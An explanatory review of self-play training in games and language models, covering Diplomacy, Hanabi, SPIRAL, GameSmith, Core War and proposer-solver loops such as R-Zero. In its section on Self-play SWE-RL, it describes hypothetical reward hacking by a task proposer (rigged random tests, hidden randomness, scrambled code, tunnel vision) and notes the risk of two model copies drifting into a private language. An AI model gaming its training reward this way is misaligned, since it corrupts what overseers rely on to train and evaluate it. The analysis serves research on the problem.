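In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. Equal players would average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%. Two of the agents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 of them (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019), and SearchBot adds a search for better moves to networks trained on human games.

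| Single player | Six other players | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A difference in strength can't easily explain the results between DORA and SearchBot. If either agent were simply stronger, it should have done well against six copies of the other, but each scored below average in that position. The same thing happened with two separate runs of DORA, as in the lever game. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably reached different equilibria in different runs, and that people play yet another.

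DORA still beat the average against DipNet, so tactical skill can make up for some lack of coordination when the other players are weak.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Self-play can gradually change an agent's conventions even if it starts from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a penalty like AlphaStar's throughout training. Each player maximises

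expected score − λ·KL(π, τ)

Here τ is a fixed network that imitates people, KL measures how far the agent's strategy π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Diplomacy, the penalty helps the agent choose the same conventions as the people it will play with.

If the expected score of each order a is Q(a), the best strategy is to choose orders with probability proportional to

τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ)

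For example, suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, and the expected scores are 0.50 for A and 0.52 for B. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it chooses B 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 it almost always does. If both orders had the same expected score, the agent would choose them as often as people do, whatever the value of λ. With the penalty, the agent can therefore follow human convention when the choice is arbitrary and depart from it when a human mistake would greatly lower the expected score.

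The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players vary in how closely they follow typical human play. When it plans, it samples different values of λ for them but uses a low value for its own moves. Four agents played in a tournament with 62 people: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had trained to do as well as possible against players that simply imitate people. Each agent played 50 games, always against six people who didn't know which player was the agent.

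| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, well outside the margins of error. Its lead over BRBot and the best human players was too small to be conclusive. In a separate test against a mixed population of agents, Diplodocus scored 28–29%, compared with 15% for an agent that began from human play but trained without the penalty. Starting from human play was therefore little help without the penalty in that test.

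Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates with other players in English, uses the same kind of penalty when it plans its moves. Diplodocus shows the penalty's effect more clearly because it can't also gain from persuasive messages.

### Are simulated people good enough?

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated people instead. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built simulated Hanabi players, starting with clones trained to imitate human play in over 147,000 games from the website hanab.live. When the clones played with themselves, they scored zero in 11–18% of two-player games and at least 66% of three-player games, because they made too many wrong plays in unfamiliar positions. The researchers therefore trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play, and this reduced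 zero scores to 0.34% of games or less.

Other researchers can test their agents against these proxies online but can't download them, which makes it harder to train an agent specifically for the test. They can use only 1,858 of the human two-player games for training. The first two-player results were:

| Agent | Trained on human games? | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 |
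| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 |
| Clone alone | Yes | 2.12 |

*Off-belief learning* first trains an agent to interpret hints by what they literally reveal, then adds further conventions in stages. Its success suggests that an agent can coordinate fairly well without human data if its conventions have an understandable basis. Human data can still help, since the best response to a clone trained on all the researchers' two-player games scored 22.59.

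The proxies closely match people in how often they give hints and how much they know about the cards they play, but two groups could match on both measures and still attach different meanings to the same hint. The proxies also play well with the original clones, which is a more relevant check, although it only compares one kind of simulated person with another. Players on hanab.live follow a shared set of written conventions, so a high score may not carry over to casual players. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need to be tested with real people.

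The Overcooked experiments give mixed evidence on how well simulated partners predict results with people. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the agent that did best with the proxy human also did best with real people, but by a smaller margin. In Jha and colleagues' study, the many-kitchen agent beat E3T in cross-play but not with people. The cross-play result covered five kitchens and the human test only two, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to rely on cross-play rankings alone. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check such rankings against human results, and describes a plan to do so with 100 people.

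Tests with people have limits too. For example, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played one short round with each of six types of agent. This measures first impressions, not how well a team would do after practice. Results can also depend on who takes part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two agents trained with human data in Hanabi games with unfamiliar human partners. Both outscored human experts overall, but the experts did clearly better when their partners were also experts.

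## Language models that play games against themselves

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. It can play a board game if a program describes the position in words and reads the chosen move from the model's reply. Researchers who train models this way usually hope that the reasoning a model practises to win will also help it answer questions in mathematics and science, and have little interest in the games themselves. They therefore use exams as the main test outside the games.

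### One model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. A training game goes like this:

1. A prompt describes the position and tells the model which seat it has (first or second player).
2. The model writes out its reasoning, followed by a move in a set format.
3. The game program carries out the move and prompts the same model to play the other seat.
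4. When the game ends, the winning seat gets 1 and the losing seat −1. Both get 0 for a draw.
5. The learning algorithm makes the winning seat's replies more likely and the losing seat's less likely.

The model always plays against its current version, not against a pool of old checkpoints. The fitness signal is the result of the game, and nothing scores the reasoning separately. A line of reasoning becomes more common if it tends to appear in winning replies, whether or not it is sound.

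### A baseline for each seat

The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so some wins reflect the seat more than the play. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a running average of results, b, for each seat in each game, and training on the difference:

b := 0.95·b + 0.05·R

A = R − b

R is the result of the game and A is the number that training uses. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The average result is then 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. Subtracting each player's average from a win, which scores 1, gives 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. The two players' results always add up to zero, so a single average over both would be zero and subtracting it would change nothing.

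When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to bare moves such as "bet", and its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, replies stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters, and scores on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. This explains why training became unstable, but not why the replies got shorter. These games may be small enough to play passably without written reasoning. If so, winning puts little selection pressure on the model to keep reasoning in writing, and that reasoning can disappear even though the model needs it for the exams.

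### Results on reasoning tests

The tests were six sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one broad test of knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives average scores on the eight tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
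|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play raised the scores of all five models, including two from outside the Qwen family. It added 8 to 10.5 points to the three "base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, but only 2.0 and 1.4 points to the other two.

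Training Qwen3-4B on Kuhn poker alone raised its average mathematics and science score by nine points to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games together. This gain is surprising for a poker game with only three cards. The model may have learned general habits of reasoning, or something more basic, such as how to finish an answer in the required format.

The game results suggest that basic skills accounted for a large part of the improvement. Against another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model was probably making illegal or unreadable moves. In Pig Dice, a dice game not used in training, the base model won 0.2% of games. Every game-trained model won at least 97.6%, including one that had practised only tic-tac-toe, and so did an ordinary instruction-following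 model with no game training. Such a uniform jump suggests that the models learned to give valid moves more than they learned about probability.

Scores this close to 100% also hide differences between the models. The poker and trading specialists won 98.8% and 98.6% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini. When the three single-game specialists played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the trading specialist won 1.1%.

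Liu and colleagues argue that the model carried specific habits over from the games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model split problems into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

These figures show that the habits occurred in both places, but not that the model learned them from the games. To establish that, we would need to know how common the habits become in a model that improves by other means. The label "case" can also be applied loosely. In one published example, the model's cases are just the separate parts of the question, under headings such as "Case 1 - Subproblem 0".

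### Fixed and random opponents

To find out whether the opponent mattered, Liu and colleagues also trained models against a random player and two fixed language models. Training against the random player did not improve reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that almost any reward would have helped by making the model's existing good habits more common. Training against the fixed language models improved reasoning somewhat, but less than self-play did, and the gains levelled off.

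| Training step | Win rate of the model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Win rate of the self-play model against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Self-play's higher score on the reasoning tests is better evidence for it than the win rates are. The paper interprets the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses, and the steady 50–52% win rate in self-play as a sign of continued learning. Neither conclusion follows, because a model that was getting better overall would also win more often against Gemini, and self-play win rates stay near 50% whether or not the model improves.

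The first row suggests one reason for self-play's advantage. As in the number games, a model that loses every game has no signal to learn from, but a model playing against a copy of itself is evenly matched from the start.

### Games written by a language model

The three small games in SPIRAL may not supply a useful signal for long. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran them and found that draws rose from 7–13% of games at the start of training to 25–31% at the end. A draw between two copies of a model gives little information about which replies were better.

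GameSmith uses GPT-5 to write new games from three templates based on SPIRAL's three games. Fixed code in each template assigns rewards and keeps private cards hidden, while GPT-5 writes the parts that determine which moves are legal and who has won. In one grid game, a player who completes a square of one colour loses, and in one card game, the hand with the higher median wins. Of 80 proposed games, 26 entered the collection. Together with SPIRAL's three games and versions with changed rules, board sizes or wording, they make 336 variants.

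A mistake in one of these programs would corrupt the fitness signal. Li and colleagues deliberately swapped winners and losers in a game's code, so that training on it would have rewarded the model for losing. The code still passed all the mechanical tests, because games still ended and rewards still added up to zero. The only check that caught the error compared the code with a second version, which a different model had written from the same rules.

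The large collection also makes SPIRAL's baselines less reliable, since a model plays each variant too rarely to build up a good average. GameSmith therefore estimates the expected result from two sources:

b = (K·y + κ·m) / (K + κ)

Here y is the average result of K other recent games with the same rules and seat, m is a prediction from earlier results across the whole collection, and κ sets the weight of m. In the main runs K is usually 4 and κ is 4, so y and m count equally. If the other four games were three wins and a loss, y is 0.5. If m is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win counts as 0.7. GameSmith also subtracts half the estimated value of the current position, so that a move from a winning position gets less credit.

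### How much comes from self-play

GameSmith trains in two stages. The model first imitates games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, then plays against a copy of itself. Li and colleagues trained other models on SPIRAL's games in the same two stages, using SPIRAL's baselines. They trained another set without games, to imitate Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems. All the models imitated the same amount of text. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

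| Starting model | Before | Non-game solutions | SPIRAL games: imitation | SPIRAL games: then self-play | GameSmith: imitation | GameSmith: then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

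Most of the improvement comes from imitation. GameSmith raised the smaller Qwen model by 19.4 points, of which self-play contributed 2.4. On the other three models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

The columns for SPIRAL's games come close to replicating SPIRAL on new starting models. After imitation, self-play on those games added 1.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points, which is consistent with the small gains in the original study for the two models that weren't base models. The two studies used different tests, but together they suggest that self-play on SPIRAL's games adds at most about two points once a model can reason in writing and present an answer. Li and colleagues didn't run self-play directly on the base models, so self-play alone might have taught them much of what imitation did.

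Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance. Two self-play runs with nearly identical settings differed by up to 1.7 points when Li and colleagues tested them after the same number of steps. They also report a selected checkpoint from each self-play run, which tends to favour lucky results, whereas they always tested the imitation models at the end of training. The gain is more credible because it appeared on all four models, but its size on any one of them is uncertain.

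The non-game solutions worked about as well as SPIRAL's games on three models and much better on Mistral-Nemo, so games don't seem to be essential. However, GameSmith's games did better than the non-game solutions on those same three models. Generated games also need no human answers. More variety among the games seems to help. With the number of imitated games held constant, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23.

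### Format, length and reasoning

A model could score higher on these exams without reasoning any better, because the grader counts an answer only if it appears in a marked box, and Li and colleagues limit each reply to 8,192 tokens. GameSmith's self-play rewards similar behaviour by penalising illegal moves and giving any reply over 15,360 tokens a score of −1.5, which is worse than losing. A model that learns to stay within the token limit and put its answer in the right place will do better at both the games and the exams.

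To test the effect of format, Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the imitation data and kept only the prompts and boxed moves. Scores fell well below those of the untrained models, from 45.5% to 28.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.1% to 8.4% for Mistral-Nemo. The trained models almost always answered immediately, and three of them put more than two thirds of their exam answers in square brackets, like moves in a game.

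This rules out boxing alone as the source of the gains, but the model may still have learned a broader lesson in presentation, such as reasoning for a while, stopping in time and then boxing the answer. The success of the non-game solutions fits that explanation, since they show the same pattern. Counting how many of the original wrong answers were unfinished or unboxed would help separate better presentation from better reasoning.

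Self-play also seems to teach some reasoning. It improved models that could already follow instructions, and on Qwen3-4B, GameSmith's self-play raised logic scores by 6.5 points after imitation had taught the format. The logic tests require deductions from stated rules, much like the decisions in the games. Gains concentrated on those tests are better evidence of reasoning than an equal rise on every test would be, although they come from one training run on one small model.

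### What the win rates add

Li and colleagues also tested how well the Qwen3-4B models played 54 variants that neither training method had used. The models played 40 games of each variant against a fixed opponent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers grouped the games into best-of-three series and counted illegal moves and overlong replies as losses.

| Training | Card games | Grid games | Trading games | All series |
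|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL games, imitation | 34.1% | 12.8% | 32.7% | 26.7% |
| SPIRAL games, then self-play | 36.2% | 18.4% | 51.0% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith, imitation | 40.1% | 36.8% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GameSmith, then self-play | 40.7% | 40.6% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

After self-play, the GameSmith model won 42.5% of its series against the fixed model and the SPIRAL model won 33.5%. Both still lost more often than they won. When the two played each other, GameSmith won 62.7%.

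Grid games made up a third of the series but account for about seven points of GameSmith's nine-point lead. The SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied cell or running out of tokens. Avoiding these losses takes some skill, since a player has to keep track of the board, but it isn't the same as finding better moves. Li and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for the GameSmith model, so we can't tell how large its lead would be in games that both models completed legally.

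The test also favours GameSmith because its model was trained on related versions of these games, while the SPIRAL model was trained on only three games. The test fairly measures the benefit of a larger collection of games, but it doesn't show which model would do better at an entirely different kind of game.

Li and colleagues trace the ranking to the checkpoints from which self-play started, because GameSmith already led by 13 points after imitation. Self-play narrowed that gap, raising the SPIRAL model's win rate by 6.8 points and the GameSmith model's by only 2.8. On the exams, the GameSmith model gained more, 2.4 points against 1.9. With only two models, this is weak evidence about how winning relates to reasoning, but it is a reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

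### Writing programs that fight

A language model can also take part in self-play without being trained. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory, and each is written to make the others crash. Their tactics include scattering instructions that stop any program that runs them and making many copies of themselves.

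Selection acts on the programs, called warriors, while the language model stays the same. In each round, the model repeatedly edits warriors, and the system keeps those that do best in battles against earlier champions. The best one becomes the new champion. At every moment of a battle, the warriors still running share a fixed amount of fitness. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor ends with 1.5 and the loser with 0.5.

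The system groups warriors by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, to keep the search from narrowing too early. A new warrior can replace only a weaker one in the same group, so an unusual warrior can survive long enough to lead to something better. Removing this rule made the search less successful.

Kumar and colleagues compared runs in which each new warrior faced only the latest champion with runs in which it faced up to ten previous champions. The longer history reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors loops among champions by 77%, which is consistent with the benefit of old opponents in other games. But part of the reduction may occur simply because each new champion changes a smaller share of the opposition, which may make successive warriors more alike, and similar agents tend to form fewer loops.

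The outside test used human-written warriors. A program GPT-4.1 mini wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of them on average. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so training against one opponent mostly produced specialists.

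Warriors became more general over several rounds against changing champions. In 96 runs from different starting warriors, champions could on average beat or tie a larger share of 317 human-written opponents as the rounds went on. One of the better warriors beat 80% of them. As in some of the number games, the warriors improved overall despite cycles, even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion, which produced the most cycles.

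In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) also used one opponent at a time. Their language models wrote search programs for many games, and the winner of each stage became the fixed opponent for the next. The resulting programs ranked near the top of a comparison with 15 established search methods, including in games not used to develop them.

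In Core War, warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each warrior's results against the human-written opponents. They compare this convergence to the evolution of eyes, which arose separately in different animals through different genes. The fitness signal depends only on what a program does in battle, so many different programs can score equally well.

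The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues also measured code similarity with a text embedding model, which may rate two programs as different when they do the same thing but are written differently.

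## Language models that write their own exercises

A language model may learn little more from a fixed set of games once it plays them well. The model could instead write new problems for itself as it improves. In this form of self-play, a *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* attempts them. One model often plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

### Writing and checking a task

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model this way on short Python programs. Each task has three parts: a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for it. The solver sees two of them and has to work out the third. A round goes like this:

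1. A prompt shows the model some of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one.
2. Python runs the new program. If the program works, its output completes the task.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and, separately, for having written a task of suitable difficulty.

Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. The solver might have to predict that output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that turns one list into the other. Python can check all three kinds of answer by running code.

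*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions in ordinary language, which Python can't check directly. One copy of the starting model writes the questions and another, the solver, answers them. Each trains while the other stays frozen. The solver answers every question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times and gets 12 six times, 15 three times and 9 once. The majority answer is 12, so training makes the solver more likely to answer 12, even if the right answer is 15.

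Both methods reward the proposer according to s, which is the share of correct answers in Absolute Zero and the share that agree with the majority in R-Zero:

Absolute Zero: 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

R-Zero: the smaller of s and 1 − s

A task with s = 50% gets a reward of 0.5 under either rule. A task with s = 10% gets 0.9 in Absolute Zero but 0.1 in R-Zero. Absolute Zero therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do, while R-Zero gives it to questions that split the solver's answers evenly.

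In early results, Zhao and colleagues report that training on self-written programming tasks raised the average mathematics score of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Huang and colleagues report that three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base by 3.8 points on general reasoning tests, although it had practised only mathematics. "Zero data" in these papers' titles means that the models trained without human-written exercises, though they had already learned from huge amounts of human text.

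### A solve rate instead of a win rate

The fitness signal in these loops is the *solve rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. The solver is rewarded for raising the solve rate, and the proposer is rewarded for keeping it within a certain range. If the solver always fails or always succeeds, neither role has anything to learn from. This resembles the loss of gradient in the number games.

A solve rate, like a win rate, depends on the opponent. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained an improved version of R-Zero for five rounds and saved 200 questions from each round. They used another model, GPT-4o, to supply the correct answers.

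| Questions from | Solver they were written for | Solver after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Round 2 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Round 3 | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 4 | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Round 5 | 47.0% | 50.5% |

The middle column stays near 50% because the proposer adapts to each new solver, so it doesn't show that the solver was improving. The last column does, since the final solver did better on every set. The questions also got harder, as the untrained model solved 47.5% of the first set and 39.0% of the last.

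A chess player can stay hard to beat only by playing well, but a proposer can also make questions hard by making them vague, contradictory or needlessly long. The solve rate doesn't distinguish these questions from useful ones.

### The best solve rate for the proposer

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, worked out what such a reward encourages. In their own system, the proposer breaks a real software project and weakens the tests that would have revealed the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code, that some fail on the broken code, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The solver then sees the broken code and the tests that the proposer removed, and has to repair the code until all the tests pass.

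If s is the share of attempts that fix the bug, the proposer's reward is

−1 if the bug fails the automatic checks

−0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

1 − 1.8·s otherwise

The reward is almost 1 for a solve rate just above zero, but aiming that low is risky for the proposer because the solver makes only eight attempts at each bug. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the proposer gets −0.8.

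We can calculate the average reward for a bug whose true solve rate is p. The expression 1 − 1.8·s gives the right reward for every valid bug except when all eight attempts fail. It then gives 1 instead of −0.8, which is 1.8 too much. The probability of eight failures is (1 − p)^8, so the expected reward is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8·p − 1.8·(1 − p)^8

| True solve rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
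|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |

Harder bugs earn a higher reward when the solver fixes them, but they also go unsolved more often. With eight attempts per bug, the expected reward is highest where 8·(1 − p)^7 = 1, which gives a solve rate p of about 26%. The expected reward changes little near that point, and Wei and colleagues put the optimum at around 20%. Changing the 0.8 in the formula wouldn't affect the optimum, but allowing sixteen attempts would lower it to about 17%, because the solver would be less likely to fail every attempt at a hard bug.

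### How a proposer could earn full reward and teach nothing

A proposer that could hold the solve rate at its optimum, whatever the solver did, would have no reason to write anything more instructive. Wei and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- **Random tests.** The proposer writes a test that passes 26% of the time regardless of the code. Training then reinforces whichever repairs happened to be lucky.
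- **Tests that only look consistent.** If every test must give the same result each time, the proposer can calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. Each different repair then gets its own arbitrary but repeatable result.
- **Hidden randomness.** If the proposer can't change the tests, it can make the program itself fail at random and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find the cause.
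- **Tunnel vision.** The proposer sticks to one kind of task and adjusts a single measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits in a multiplication.

Tunnel vision is the most general of these because it doesn't require control over the tests, so it could occur even in Absolute Zero, where Python checks every answer correctly. For instance, a proposer could chain small problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each one right 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26%. When the solver improves to 90%, the proposer can extend the chain to thirteen, which brings the solve rate back to 25%. The solver gets better at this one kind of problem until it can improve no further, without practising any other kind.

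This is where task-writing differs from chess or Go. In those games, a player who exploits the rules more fully is a better player, so longer training is generally desirable. A proposer that exploits its reward more fully may be a worse teacher. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the self-play:

- Base the tasks on large and varied collections of real material, such as code or documents.
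- Keep the proposer close to its original instructions, and stop before it reaches tunnel vision.
- Don't use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued exposure to human language, because two copies could drift into a private one.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their proposer used them. One of their experiments suggests it was far from doing so. When they ignored the solve rate and rewarded the proposer only for passing the automatic checks, the solver did almost as well. They suspect that eight attempts give too noisy an estimate of the solve rate for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard. If so, the weak fitness signal may also have kept the proposer from learning to exploit the system, and a more capable proposer or a longer run could change that.

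### Decline after three rounds

Li and colleagues found a less deliberate kind of narrowing in R-Zero, which already penalises repetition. R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by how many words and phrases they share, and gives lower rewards to questions in larger groups. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds instead of the usual three and compared it with their own version, R-Diverse. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

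| Model and method | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With R-Zero, the smaller model lost almost everything it had gained. The larger one lost only 1.6 points, which could partly be chance.

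Li and colleagues trace the decline to two "diversity illusions". The *local* illusion arises because the penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can bring back questions from earlier rounds. GPT-4o rated 71% of R-Zero's new questions as equivalent to an earlier one, and this later rose to 84%. The *surface* illusion arises because the penalty compares wording. For example, a question about finding the number of chickens and rabbits from their total heads and legs shares few words with a similar one about vehicles and wheels, but both need the same algebra.

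R-Diverse addresses the local illusion by keeping a memory of questions from all earlier rounds. The proposer loses reward if a new question closely resembles any one of them or is too similar to the collection as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data. This serves much the same purpose as keeping old checkpoints in an opponent pool.

To address the surface illusion, R-Diverse uses another language model to translate each question into a short Python program that solves it, with names like "chickens" replaced by neutral symbols. R-Diverse then compares the programs instead of the questions.

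Either remedy alone seems to prevent most of the decline. After five rounds, the smaller model scored 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, compared with 42.9 for R-Zero. This supports the explanation that repetition caused the decline. R-Diverse reduced repetition but did not eliminate it, and GPT-4o still judged 53% of its new questions equivalent to earlier ones.

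### Stagnation after one round

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's problems start much earlier than one would infer from the scores. Most of the change in the proposer happened between the first and second rounds. The solver's average agreement with itself rose from 50% to 86% for the 4B model and from 71% to 92% for the 8B model. Training keeps only questions with 30–70% agreement, so most of the new questions were too easy to use.

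Measures of the number of question types and of how much a model could learn from the questions also stopped changing after the second round. Word overlap stayed flat throughout, so a designer who monitored only wording would have seen no change.

Their remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary and changes the blocked part with every batch. The proposer can't keep using one template if some of the words it needs may be blocked in the next batch. Symbols that the format requires are never blocked. The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds.

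| Model | Before training | R-Zero | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary helped the larger model by 4.4 points but hurt the smaller one. Over four fifths of the larger model's gain came from three competition tests with only 30 or 40 problems each, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

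Both studies found that R-Zero's questions become repetitive, but their results for the two model sizes conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 4B model had lost nearly all its gain by round five, while the 8B model kept most of its gain. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the 4B model was still eight points above its starting score, while the 8B model had gained almost nothing. The studies used different tests, and Dineen and colleagues trained the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority answer. Either difference might explain the conflict.

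Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the self-play loop. They took the last round's questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model scored 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on ordinary R-Zero questions, and 41.3 after training on the more varied questions from vocabulary dropout. With the wrong answers filtered out, even the repetitive R-Zero questions produced most of the gain.

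In the first round, 56–81% of the proposer's answers were correct, depending on the run, but by the last round only about 32–39% were. In the 8B runs, vocabulary dropout roughly doubled the number of usable questions with correct answers, from 163 to 325, but their share of all usable questions fell from 32% to 23%. When the solver's answers disagree, the question may be hard or it may make no sense, and a majority vote doesn't distinguish between the two.

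### Tying the loop to something outside it

Running programs removes the problem of wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to give a large advantage in short training runs. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.1 across ten mathematics and general reasoning tests before training. It averaged 33.6 after training with Absolute Zero, 34.6 with R-Zero, and 34.2 with SPIRAL, which uses games instead of exercises. These three methods use very different fitness signals but led to nearly the same score, which suggests that much of the early gain comes from something they all teach, such as how to work through a problem and present an answer. Accurate checking may matter more in later rounds, when R-Zero's answers get worse.

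Program execution also leaves the choice of tasks entirely to the model. Wei and colleagues compare this to a person who can learn only by using a Python interpreter. That person could master Python but would never learn how people build large software, because the rules of the language don't contain that knowledge.

Real documents can supply some of the missing knowledge. Wei and colleagues describe SPICE, a 2025 system that writes its tasks from a collection of documents, and report that it improved general reasoning more than methods that don't use documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer and solver loop to agents that search for information, and reports that these agents match or exceed strong agents trained on human-written questions. Documents add new subjects and facts, but unlike programs, they can't be run to check an answer, so a proposer that misreads a passage may write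 a question with the wrong answer.

Code repositories provide both varied material and a way to check answers. Wei and colleagues used them for self-play training of a 32-billion-parameter model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a model that practised on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same projects. The skill carried over to a different format, since both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play model had seen only tests.

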